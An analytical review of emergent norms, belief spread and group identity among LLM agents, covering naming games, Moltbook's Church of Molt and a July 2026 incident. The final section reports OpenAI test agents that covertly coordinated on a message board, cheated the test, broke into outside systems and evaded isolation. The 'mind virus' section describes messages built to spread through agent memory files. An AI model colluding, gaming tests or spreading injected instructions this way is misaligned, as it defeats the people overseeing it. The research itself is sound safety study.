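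As the population grew, the favored word won more reliably. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won in 59.9% of populations of three, 72.0% of populations of ten, 98.1% of populations of 100, and essentially all populations of 1,000. An equation for very large populations explains why:

*rate of change of xₖ = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)*

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term removes agents whose memory changes in a new encounter, and the sum adds those that arrive at memory k. The equation has no randomness, so the same starting point always gives the same result. In a small population, a few early matches can by chance fill most memories with the less favored word before the model's preference has had much effect, but such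 chance effects average out in a large population.

The population size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely. Two agents were enough for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", while Qwen needed about 10,000 with "Black" and "White". With two other word pairs, large Llama 3.1 populations often failed to agree.

These results make conventions poor evidence of group identity in large populations of one model. Two human villages can adopt different greetings and use them to recognize outsiders. But if two populations of a thousand GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", both would almost certainly settle on "African", so the convention could not distinguish them. The simulations also reproduced the populations' behavior from the responses of a single copy. The collective preference therefore comes from a tendency in every copy, although it appears only when the copy has past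 encounters to respond to. Flint and colleagues did not test populations that mix several models or agents that can meet only their neighbors, and either might behave differently.

### Stubborn agents and political opinions

A few agents that never change their minds can also move a population's opinions. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed five agents with fixed, extreme views among 99 others in a simulated congressional election. The agents rated their views on seven-point scales before and after exchanging messages. The average rating moved 2.8 to 2.9 points toward the extremists' position on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, but only 0.9 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6. No agent refused to answer or added a disclaimer, so refusals don't explain Claude's smaller shift.

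The averages include the extremists, but five agents out of 104 can account for at most 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. It is less certain how much of the shift the extremists caused. The researchers compared the final ratings with those from before the discussion, so some of the shift might have occurred without any extremists, just because the agents talked.

### A religion planted in Minecraft

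Adoption is harder to count for beliefs than for names, which either match or don't, because a belief can change as it spreads and an agent can mention it without holding it. In an early attempt, *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) put 500 agents into the video game Minecraft for two and a half hours. About 200 started in six towns and the rest in the countryside.

Twenty agents in the town of Meadowbrook were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion devoted to the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The researchers gave them personalities that made them eager to convert others. Any other agent counted as a "direct convert" once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an "indirect convert" if it said only "pasta" or "spaghetti". An indirect convert could later become a direct convert, but no agent could return to an earlier category.

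This measure would count an agent as a direct convert even if it told a priest it had no interest in the Spaghetti Monster, and as an indirect convert if it offered a neighbor some pasta. The count was still rising after two hours, but it could not have fallen even if every convert had lost interest. It does show that talk of the religion spread as priests and other agents traveled between towns. A language model that summarized the agents' goals described the religion as a humorous way of building community through pasta-themed gatherings, so some agents may have treated it more as a theme for social events than as a faith.

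TechRadar's *AI characters find religion in Minecraft* reported that the characters "suddenly found religion", although it also mentioned the priests, whose doctrine and urge to spread it came from the researchers. The run can therefore show that agents repeat and pass on a religion they are given, but not that they would invent one or feel a need for one. The researchers presented the run as a controlled introduction of a religion, and acknowledged that agents built on models trained on human knowledge can't show how social institutions emerge from nothing.

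In the same run, agents in Woodhaven talked a lot about the environment, while pranks were popular in Clearwater. Nobody assigned these interests to the towns, so they are better candidates for local culture than the religion. But each town started with only about 33 ordinary agents, whose personalities a language model had generated at random, and the researchers analyzed a single run. A few environmentalists who happened to start in Woodhaven could have produced the difference. Repeated runs, like those of Alisch and colleagues, would show whether the towns' interests came from interaction or from the personalities the agents started with.

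### Messages that agents pass on

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure of adoption. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. The researchers wrote software that optimized messages to spread, so the experiments show what can spread under favorable conditions, not how often this happens on its own.

In the first experiment, six agents formed a team for a coding project. One had instructions to promote a cause and could only message its teammates. The cause was the welfare of AI systems, the welfare of whales, the dominance of one country, or the dominance of AI over humans. Each agent had 30 turns. At the end, the other five agents received an automated warning that their context was about to be erased and had a last chance to write in their memory files. A language model then scored each file from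 0 to 3, and only a 3, for clear advocacy of the cause, counted as adoption.

Harmless causes generally spread more easily than harmful ones. In one run, agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 left their coding project and began writing software to interpret whale calls. Adoption was low when the first agent could reach only one teammate, because that teammate then had to persuade the rest.

The second experiment tested whether a message could pass through a chain of brief meetings between strangers. An agent carrying the message met a new agent, and each had ten turns. The program then erased the conversation and kept only the new agent's files. If those files contained the message and were likely to make the agent spread it, that agent carried it to the next meeting. If a carrier turns a new agent into another carrier with probability *p*, the message can keep spreading when each carrier meets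 more than 1/*p* new agents.

Some of these messages promoted a belief, while others asked for a specific action, such as creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency. The success of the action messages depended heavily on where the carrier had stored the text. Carriers converted 55% of the agents they met if the text was in a file that the program added to every prompt, but 17% if it was in another file. In the second case, carriers often never mentioned the message. By the 1/*p* rule, a carrier needs to meet about two agents to convert one on average in the first case, and about six in the second. An agent's commitment to a message depended on which text was in its prompt, as did the bond between Leonard and Mary in Alisch and colleagues' simulation.

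Beliefs also changed along the chain. One message about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and kept only the agents' practice of acknowledging one another. Another, about American dominance, came to be about the kind of computer system the agents were running on. The share of agents that passed something on didn't fall as the original belief faded, so a high rate of spread doesn't mean the agents share a belief. Messages kept their content better when agents copied them word for word, which is closer to forwarding a chain letter than to being persuaded.

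Susceptibility varied with both the model and the message.

| Model | AI dominance in the coding team | Action messages in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread about as well as on Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Did not spread |

On Sonnet 4.6, even the first agent refused to pass on the message in its instructions and warned the other agent about it. The results for GPT-5.4 show that resistance to one kind of message doesn't guarantee resistance to another. The researchers optimized the messages on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so the other models might be more susceptible to messages optimized for them.

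A one-paragraph warning protected agents almost completely. It told them that some ideas try to spread themselves and that they should not comply, and the action messages stopped spreading. The researchers then tried more than 150 new messages against warned Haiku agents, and none spread beyond the first agent it reached. Some warned agents persuaded a carrier to delete the message. Agents were also harder to convert when they had work to do or believed they were on social media. Papadopoulos and colleagues found no clear case of sustained agent-to-agent spread on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

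### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Agents can also arrive at the same themes when nobody plants a message. Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and told them little more than that they were free to do what they wanted. According to the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness or their own existence in 90–100% of conversations. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, they used the word "consciousness" an average of 96 times per conversation.

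By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages that stood for silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to drift toward from many starting points. The company had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way, and the same tendency had appeared in other Claude models.

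When the copies could end the conversation, they ended it after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other but hadn't reached the spiritual stage, so that stage depends partly on the experimenters keeping the conversation going. Jake Eaton, who interviewed the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, described the process as a kind of feedback loop. This is plausible because each reply becomes part of the other copy's prompt. If a copy tends to answer a warm message with a slightly warmer one, two copies will gradually push each other to an extreme that neither would reach in one reply.

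Claude Opus 4 also reached the spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where it had a specific task or role rather than a free conversation with a copy of itself. *Section 5*, an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports less spiritual behavior in that model than in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That comparison comes from an automated audit, so it doesn't show what two copies of the newer model would discuss in a free conversation.

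### Shared culture or a shared tendency

Similar language appeared in the mind virus experiments, where the messages and the agents that adopted them often mentioned resonance, consciousness, continuity or a coming unity, and described agents as "nodes" in a network. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this recurring style a "viral persona". It may have developed because such language helps a message spread, or it may have come from the language model that wrote the messages.

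To find out, they had that model write new messages that had never passed between agents. Some requests used the original wording, while others left out phrases that might suggest the themes. The table shows how often each theme appeared.

| Theme | New messages, neutral request | New messages, original request | Messages optimized to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, signals, echoes | 23% | 29% | 22% |
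| Protocols and order | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Invented technical language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Agents as "nodes" | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| Convergence or unity | 45% | 50% | 14% |

Most of the themes were already common before any message had spread, so the agents didn't develop this style together. Other models produced it too, with Llama 3.3 a notable exception. The themes may still help messages spread. Removing them generally made messages less successful, with the largest effect on harmful ones, though some spread well without them. In two models, strengthening the internal activity associated with the themes made agents contact others more often. But the texts used to find that activity may also have differed in how strongly they urged agents to share, which could explain the result.

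A culture passes from one member to another, so populations that have never been in contact can have different cultures. A tendency that a model acquired in training should instead appear in each population independently. The spiritual conversations point to such a tendency, since pairs of Claude copies repeatedly reached the same themes without access to other pairs' conversations. The viral persona also points to a tendency. The favored names in large populations are a less clear case, because agents learn the convention from one another, but the model largely determines which convention they learn.

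The mind virus experiments come closer to culture in that an idea passed between agents. The coding agents were unlikely to take up whale conservation without a teammate urging them to. But the idea still began with an instruction from the researchers, and a model that will adopt almost any harmless cause may be showing agreeableness more than conviction.

### What a group's belief system would require

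Besides shared beliefs, a group's belief system needs a boundary, members who see themselves as belonging, and enough persistence to outlast any one member.

The letter that wins a naming game persists as long as agents keep playing and nobody disrupts it. But the prompt never mentions a population, so the agents have no group to identify with. Claude copies often talk about being one when they converse, but the unity they describe includes the whole universe, so nobody is outside it. Neither copy carries that unity into another conversation. The Pastafarians had a doctrine and priests, but the researchers didn't test whether converts trusted or helped one another more than they did other agents.

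Some of the Gemini 3 Flash agents that adopted AI dominance came closest to having all three. They wrote in their memory files that they belonged to a "sovereign network", and they discussed converting or "purging" teammates that hadn't joined. Agents that had started with ordinary coding instructions also began such discussions among themselves. The program had given these agents no team labels, and their hostility toward outsiders was based on a belief.

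However, the division between loyal and disloyal agents could have come from the message itself. One set of starting instructions that Papadopoulos and colleagues print already condemned agents that kept working on their assigned tasks. The coding teams also lasted only 30 turns and never replaced a member, so their persistence is untested. Some messages in the chain survived ten successive handovers to new agents with much of their ideology intact, but there the researchers measured only whether agents held the belief and passed it on, not how they treated agents that rejected it.

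## New religions among people and the Church of Molt

Sociologists have long asked why a few new religions last while most soon disappear. Their answers suggest what to look for in the Church of Molt, a religion that appeared in January 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. No experimenter introduced it, unlike the Pastafarianism in Project Sid, but people may still have contributed to it.

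### Why some new religions last

In the early 1960s, John Lofland and Rodney Stark observed a small group in California, an early branch of the Unification Church, that expected God to transform the world within a few years. In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), they report that converts had usually been searching for a religious answer to their problems, but so had many people who heard the same message and never joined. Unlike them, the converts had made friends in the group and had few close ties outside it.

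Stark and William Bainbridge's *Networks of Faith* (1980) adds figures from Mormon missionaries. When missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, about one approach in a thousand led to a conversion. When they met someone in the home of a Mormon friend or relative, about half of those meetings did. This comparison overstates the influence of friendship, because people who agree to such a meeting are probably interested already, but with a 500-fold difference, friendship could still matter a lot.

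Keeping members is a separate problem. People can enjoy a congregation's company and help while contributing little. Laurence Iannaccone argues in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994) that strict demands, such as unusual clothes or a ban on alcohol, drive these free riders away. Those who stay take part more, so membership becomes worth more to each of them.

Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested a related idea on 83 nineteenth-century American communes in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003). Religious communes with more costly rules lasted longer, but secular ones did not, so sacrifice alone doesn't seem to keep a group together. Commitment may also have led to some of the costly rules, since a commune can ask more of members who are already committed.

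In *Why Religious Movements Succeed or Fail* (1996), Stark lists conditions for growth. A new religion does better if it resembles what recruits already believe, if events can't easily disprove its doctrines, and if it is strict but not too strict. It needs leaders whose authority members accept, and many of its members must recruit others. Members also need close bonds with one another and some ties to outsiders, whom they might recruit.

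One famous study seemed to show that failure can strengthen a faith. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter studied followers of Dorothy Martin, who predicted a great flood for December 21, 1954. According to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), when no flood came, members who had waited together kept their faith and began to seek converts. Thomas Kelly disputes this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), which draws on newly opened archives. He argues that the group had sought converts before the date and gave up its beliefs soon after it. He also found that the researchers had interfered, with Riecken posing as a spiritual authority. Kelly's challenge makes the study a poor basis for predictions about agents, but the study is still a useful warning, like the Robbers Cave camp, that researchers may steer a group they are supposed to be watching.

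The rest of this research suggests five predictions about a lasting religion among agents.

| Prediction | Based on | What to look for on Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ties come before belief | Lofland, Stark and Bainbridge | Repeated two-way contact between members and recruits |
| Membership has a cost | Iannaccone, Sosis and Bressler | A sacrifice that a half-hearted agent would refuse |
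| Members influence one another | Lofland and Stark | Changes in what agents write and do after contact |
| Many members recruit | Stark | Preaching by agents other than the founder |
| The group outlasts its founder's efforts | Stark | Activity that continues when the founder goes quiet |

### An agent founds a church

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026. Matt Schlicht built it to work like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in topic forums called "submolts" while humans watch. By March 3 it had 2.85 million registered agents, 1.77 million posts and 12.1 million comments, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026).

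Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that stores an agent's identity in text files. According to *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), one file wakes the agent on a schedule, another, called SOUL.md, describes its character, and a third holds a compressed record of its past. The agent loads these files every time it wakes, so anyone who edits them changes how it behaves.

The Church of Molt's first known post, on January 29 at 20:40 UTC, announced that the church was open and that "63 Prophet seats remain." The next day, the agent's owner wrote on X that he had given the agent access to Moltbook and gone to sleep. In the post, which ForkLog reproduces, he says the agent designed the faith, wrote its theology and built its website, and that he woke up to 43 prophets.

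Accounts differ on the founder's name. Scott Alexander calls the founder Memeothy, the First Prophet, in *Moltbook*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post covering the site's first weekend. Hyde (2026) writes in *Prophet bots* that the founder was an agent called RenBot, which took the title "The Shellbreaker".

The religion, Crustafarianism, has an origin story based on agents' technical limits. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and cannot use anything outside it. In the story, agents once lived in "one brittle shell", meaning a single context window. When the shell cracked, their identity scattered, until a being called the Claw taught them to molt as lobsters do, shedding what is stale and keeping what is true.

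Hyde counts five tenets, three shells, three rituals, 32 verses and an oath for prophets. The religion also has a guiding text, "The Book of Molt", according to Fortune (2026). Much of the teaching is practical advice for software agents, such as "Praise the bug report", and RenBot called the religion "a practical myth". Hyde finds no moral code as such. She likens Crustafarianism to what psychologists call extrinsic religiosity, in which people practice a religion for its social or practical benefits.

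The doctrine fits Stark's advice that a new religion should resemble what recruits already believe. The human text used to train models includes writing about prophets and scripture, and agents on the site often wrote about memory. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found the word "memory" about 102 times per 1,000 messages. OpenClaw had previously been called Moltbot, so the agent could have taken the lobster imagery, both the claw and the molting, from the names of its own software.

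The first 64 agents to join became Prophets and could add verses to the scripture. The church also offered an installation command. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that running it replaces an agent's SOUL.md and memory with versions containing the church's gospel.

In Iannaccone's theory, sacrifices such as giving up alcohol separate committed recruits from half-hearted ones, because only the committed will make them. The installation doesn't separate agents this way, although losing one's character and memories sounds like a greater sacrifice than any commune demanded. An agent needs no commitment beforehand, because the new file supplies it. The agent could run the command out of mild curiosity, or its owner could run it, and the next time the agent woke it would find instructions to believe. If it then praises the Claw, it may just be following its prompt.

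Alexander suggests a better test, which is whether agents whose Moltbook religion forbade using software tools on the Sabbath would also stop using them in their ordinary work for their owners. The rituals Hyde describes require much less. They include renaming, relinking and compressing, which are useful housekeeping for an agent whatever it believes.

### Many comments, few relationships

Agents on Moltbook are unlikely to convert through friendship, because they rarely talk to each other twice. Holtz found that in the site's first three and a half days, posts received their first comment after a median of 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. Exact copies of other messages made up 34.1% of all messages.

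Researchers measure mutual contact by reciprocity, the share of ties in which both agents respond to each other. Holtz puts it at 19.7%, compared with 30–70% on some human networks. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports only about 1% over the first twelve days, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports about the same over fourteen.

Much of this gap probably comes from what each study counts. Holtz includes replies to comments, so an author who answers a commenter creates a two-way tie. The other two studies count only comments on posts, so a two-way tie requires the author to comment on one of the commenter's own posts. Agents therefore sometimes answered those who wrote to them but almost never sought them out later. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents began with a little-noticed new post in the feed, and under 1% began with a mention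 of the other agent.

Most accounts were also active too briefly to form relationships. Price and colleagues found that the median time between an account's first and last recorded action was 2.48 minutes. In 68.6% of the submolts they studied, only one agent had ever posted.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found a few prominent hubs and little sustained exchange in data from about five days after launch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) emphasizes similarities to human communities, such as a few accounts and posts attracting most of the activity. These findings are compatible because, as Holtz points out, networks can show such large-scale patterns without anything most people would call social interaction.

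All these figures describe the whole site, and Crustafarians may have had closer ties than other agents or used private channels. But the church's first recruits had little time to form such ties. If the owner's account is right, 43 prophets signed up within about a day of the first post. That looks more like the recruitment of strangers who were unusually willing to join. Since joining took so little effort, it may have meant little more than taking part in a joke.

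### Contact that leaves little trace

Agents might still have changed one another without becoming friends. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for such changes in 290,251 posts and 1.84 million comments made up to February 8. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which let them calculate how similar any two posts were. When an agent commented on a post, they compared what it wrote before and after:

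*influence = similarity of the agent's later posts to that post − similarity of its earlier posts to that post*

Suppose an agent comments on a post about the Claw. The agent's previous 20 posts have an average similarity of 0.20 to that post, and its next 20 average 0.26, so the influence is 0.06. Similarity could also rise because the whole site had started talking about lobsters, so the researchers made the same calculation for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. If random posts also scored 0.06, a score of 0.06 for the Claw post would be little evidence that it had influenced the agent.

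On average, the influence was about zero, and the scores were similar to those for random posts. Upvotes didn't seem to matter either. The researchers took ten posts by an agent, picked out the most and least popular 30%, and checked which kind the next ten posts resembled more. Agents moved toward their popular posts no more than they would have if the votes had been shuffled. Agents also didn't drift toward the site's average subject matter over time. Ming Li and colleagues conclude that what an agent writes depends mainly on its model or its initial instructions.

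They also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid recommendations, which didn't agree with each other. The accounts at the center of the comment network changed from day to day. A site with a widely accepted prophet should have produced better answers, though none of these results is specific to religion.

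This seems to conflict with laboratory experiments in which agents readily copied one another's answers and habits. The difference may be due to what agents can read when they act. In the experiments, an agent's prompt contains the other agents' words when it makes a choice. On Moltbook, an agent that reads a sermon in the morning may have no record of it by the afternoon unless it saves something to its files.

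Alexander describes a case that fits this explanation. An agent called AI-Noon reminded its owner of Islamic prayer times and wrote about Islamic philosophy. Another agent, Eudaemon_0, took up AI-Noon's idea of *ikhlas*, or sincerity, and began to mention it everywhere. Eudaemon_0 said it had learned more about the idea in a private conversation with AI-Noon. Alexander guesses that the messaging app kept such messages in Eudaemon_0's prompt permanently. The church's installation command would work similarly, by changing what an agent reads every time it wakes.

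In the study of influence, two accounts wrote about 18% of all the comments, so spam may strongly affect the averages. An average near zero is also consistent with a few real conversions. A more direct test would compare Crustafarians' posts before and after they joined with those of similar agents that never joined, ideally including what the agents did outside Moltbook.

### One preacher and a small following

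Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook posts through March 18 for ideas that agents passed on to one another. They excluded a spam campaign for one cryptocurrency token, which cut the collection from 1.4 million posts to 0.7 million. About 35,000 of the remaining posts contained phrases such as "you must share", and a language model classified around 2,000 of these, by about 400 agents, as attempts to spread something. The researchers then looked for similar posts by other agents.

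In nearly every case, one agent or a few had written most of the posts. In the most prominent example, posts asked agents to write in a submolt called "askmoltys" and to copy the request into all their future posts. Seven accounts, all posting at the same steady rate, wrote most of these posts. Some other agents followed the instructions but stopped soon after the seven did.

Crustafarianism was the only exception, and a partial one. One agent wrote most of its posts too. A post titled "A Call to the 45" urged members to carry the "Clawspel" to Discord servers, Slack workspaces and their humans' social networks. Few seem to have preached on Moltbook itself, since fewer than ten posts with the installation instructions came from other agents. Stark's theory requires many members who recruit, but the church seems to have had hardly any. Its rival Emergence, a vaguer faith about awakening to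 consciousness, also relied on one agent, TokhyAgent, which posted hundreds of invitations.

However, other agents wrote more about Crustafarianism than about askmoltys, and some kept writing about it after the main preacher slowed down. This is the best evidence that some of the activity was organic, but it is modest, because the activity continued only a little longer. Papadopoulos and colleagues also note that Crustafarianism was popular among humans online, so an owner who had read about the church could have sent an agent to join it.

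Stark and Bainbridge used the term "audience cults" for followings in which people take in a doctrine through books, broadcasts or lectures but barely organize. The term fits the Church of Molt better than "church" does. It had a doctrine, a founder and titles for its members, but there is little sign that members dealt with one another as members. None of these studies tested whether Crustafarians trusted or helped each other more than they did other agents. The founder also doesn't seem to have drawn a sharp boundary between its religion and others, since it told the Emergentists that the two religions might be facets of the same truth.

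Comparing the Church of Molt with successful human religions is a little unfair, because most new human religions also stay tiny and depend on their founders. The church failed these tests within weeks, so it gives little evidence of a group, but its failure doesn't show that agents are incapable of religion.

### How much people steered

Moltbook could not enforce its promise that humans would only watch. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site then claimed, and the news site 404 Media found that an exposed database let people post as any agent. Even without access to the database, an owner could write an agent's character, tell it what to post or suggest a religion to it.

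Ning Li tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents typically wake every few hours, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while one that a person prompts should be more erratic. For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated:

*irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap*

Accounts scoring below 0.5 counted as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The human-influenced group included the account behind the first Crustafarian post and those that first posted about consciousness and cryptocurrency, two other topics that drew wide attention. Li concludes that people were behind most of the famous episodes on Moltbook.

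The scores don't identify human influence as well as this suggests. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of those occasions would score about 0.7, so Li's method would not count it as autonomous even if no human ever intervened. Outages can distort the scores even more. The site shut down for about 44 hours after the security breach. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours between posts and one of 44 would score above 1.4, well into the human-influenced range, unless the calculation leaves out the shutdown.

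Li also stresses that no viral topic began with a clearly autonomous account. But Li could use timing to classify the first account for only four of the six topics studied. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

Li's main check on the method is the shutdown. Afterward, owners had to restore their agents' access by hand, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that people were actively running the irregular accounts. Yet Li also reports that the share of autonomous accounts rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and explains the rise by saying that these agents needed no manual reconfiguration. The two explanations can't both be right. Li's restart date of February 3 is also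 puzzling, because Ming Li and colleagues recorded 19,753 agents in the comment network on February 2.

The share of posts about Crustafarianism fell from 0.51% before the shutdown to 0.18% afterward. Ning Li takes this as a sign that the topic had depended on people, though fading novelty would have the same effect. Use of the phrase "my human" fell even further, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li attributes its popularity to suggestions in the site's instructions rather than to individual owners.

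Timing also can't show who thought of the religion. An owner could write a prophet's character into SOUL.md and leave the agent to preach on schedule, or wake an agent by hand and let it choose its own subject. Evidence of autonomy has the same limit. Lewis studied three Moltbook agents whose machine signatures, in her view, rule out a human operating them. Such signatures can show that no person typed the posts, but a person could still have shaped the agents' instructions.

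The evidence that an agent founded the church is largely the word of the agent's owner. Alexander suspected that the church had human help because agents on the site were much better at starting projects than at continuing them, and Crustafarianism and Emergence were exceptions. Price and colleagues say that how much came from people and how much from agents can't be determined from public posts, which is the safest conclusion about the church's origin. An agent could plausibly have written the scripture overnight, since language models readily write mock-religious prose, but it is less likely that people played no part in the publicity, the recruiting or the church's survival.

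### The platform and the church later in 2026

Agents kept posting on Moltbook after the excitement passed. The October 2026 version of De Marzo, Marin and Garcia's study covers more than 4 million posts, over twice as many as the site had in early March, and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. If those totals are comparable with the March ones, posts added since then drew about three comments each on average, down from almost seven.

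In June, the Church of Molt still had a website, where it claimed 1,061 adherents, according to Hyde. If each was a separate active agent, they would make up about 0.6% of the 185,000. But if the website counts everyone who has ever joined, the total can never fall, as with the count of Pastafarian converts in Project Sid. The agents' current files would have to be checked to find out how many still read the gospel when they wake.

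## The message-board collective of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test found a way to communicate, cheated on the test and broke into outside systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, and no human told them to form a team. Unlike the records from Moltbook, the records from this episode include the agents' private reasoning as well as their message-board posts.

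OpenAI let three outsiders study these records on its premises for six days. Two work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read in six days, so they had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the analysis. They warn that it often adopted the agents' perspective and may have made them seem better coordinated than they were.

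### How the agents organized themselves

The board began when one agent asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent that found the board wrote in its private reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

Agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks. The one that opened the board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and much more time left to run. It took a similar name, and the first agent handed over its notes. The second agent became the main coordinator. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters to find agents near the end of their runs and persuade them to try risky experiments.

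The agents developed rules for shared work. An agent could post HOLD to make others pause or VETO to block a plan. Some shared resources had an owner, and only the owner could change them. One such resource disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule, so it checked how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the copy when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well when another agent gave the board about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan before going ahead.

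Some customs spread by imitation. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, which suggests the idea came easily to this model, but a later agent copied the mailbox after seeing one in use. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing messages cryptographically, and nineteen had done so by the end of the day. A later wave of agents found the board and adopted the practice too.

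### Why agents joined the attack

Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% soon took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Participation had been about 20% until one agent confirmed that an important step worked.

Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever used the board. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) points out that an agent was unlikely to find it without already looking for ways to cheat. So we can't conclude that nine in ten agents of this kind would join such an effort.

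GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasons that 100 agents gave in their private reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about or reach the program that scored the test | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
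| Follow an assignment or division of labor | 25 |
| Reset the software their task was about | 25 |
| Help peers, strengthen the collective or return favors | 21 |

Among the reasons for joining the project, the one closest to group loyalty ranked last, and even that category includes returning favors. The investigators also report that agents often expressed a desire to help the "collective". This is compatible with the ranking, which covers only the decision to join one project, while their broader impression comes from several days of work on many projects. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully.

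### Agents that risked their own task

Some experiments could give the other agents useful information but might end the run of the agent that tried them. An agent called 53927 volunteered for one, and its transcript ends right afterward. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents pressed one another to accept such sacrifices "in a very human way".

Sacrifice for the group is the most demanding sense of group identity, so these cases matter more than talk of a collective. But several of the volunteers thought they had little left to lose, because they had seen an answer they weren't supposed to have and believed the scoring program would fail them for it. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another tried to delay its experiment by two hours, but a recruiter reminded it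 of its promise and argued that its score was already lost, while the result could save hundreds of others. The volunteer appears to have gone ahead.

By contrast, the agent that invented one of these experiments thought it still had a good chance of passing. It removed the experiment from its own run minutes before finishing because it judged the risk too high for the benefit. The volunteers' choices therefore look more like Chen's costless task than the stake task, at least as the volunteers saw them. But OpenAI's scoring program didn't make the check they feared, so some may have given up a passing score without knowing it.

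### Explanations that don't need a group identity

A shared goal explains much of the cooperation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Most agents there faced the same obstacle, and a general way around it would help them all. But an agent that cared only about its own score would let others do the work and take the risks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding.

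Similarity between the agents may have helped them act together. About 95% of those in the attack ran on one unreleased research model, and copies of a model in the same situation tend to make the same decision, so hundreds can act together without caring about one another. Wijk and colleagues suggest that similarity may also explain how agents understood very terse messages from strangers. But similar agents don't always cooperate. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude agents work on the same software with slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down and often resorted to sabotage.

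Some of the everyday sharing is consistent with agents expecting help in return. OpenAI describes agents that offered their expertise in exchange for help, and two agents agreed to run the same protective process for each other. But explicit trades were rare, and some agents passed on their knowledge as their runs ended, when it was too late to get help in return.

A general readiness to help other agents explains those last gifts better. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In rare cases during training, agents had improvised ways to communicate without permission, and the training reinforced this behavior. A model with such habits might help any agent that asked, whether or not it saw that agent as a fellow member. OpenAI concluded that its agents "are not thoroughly discerning about whom they collaborate with", whereas in-group bias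 would require them to be more selective.

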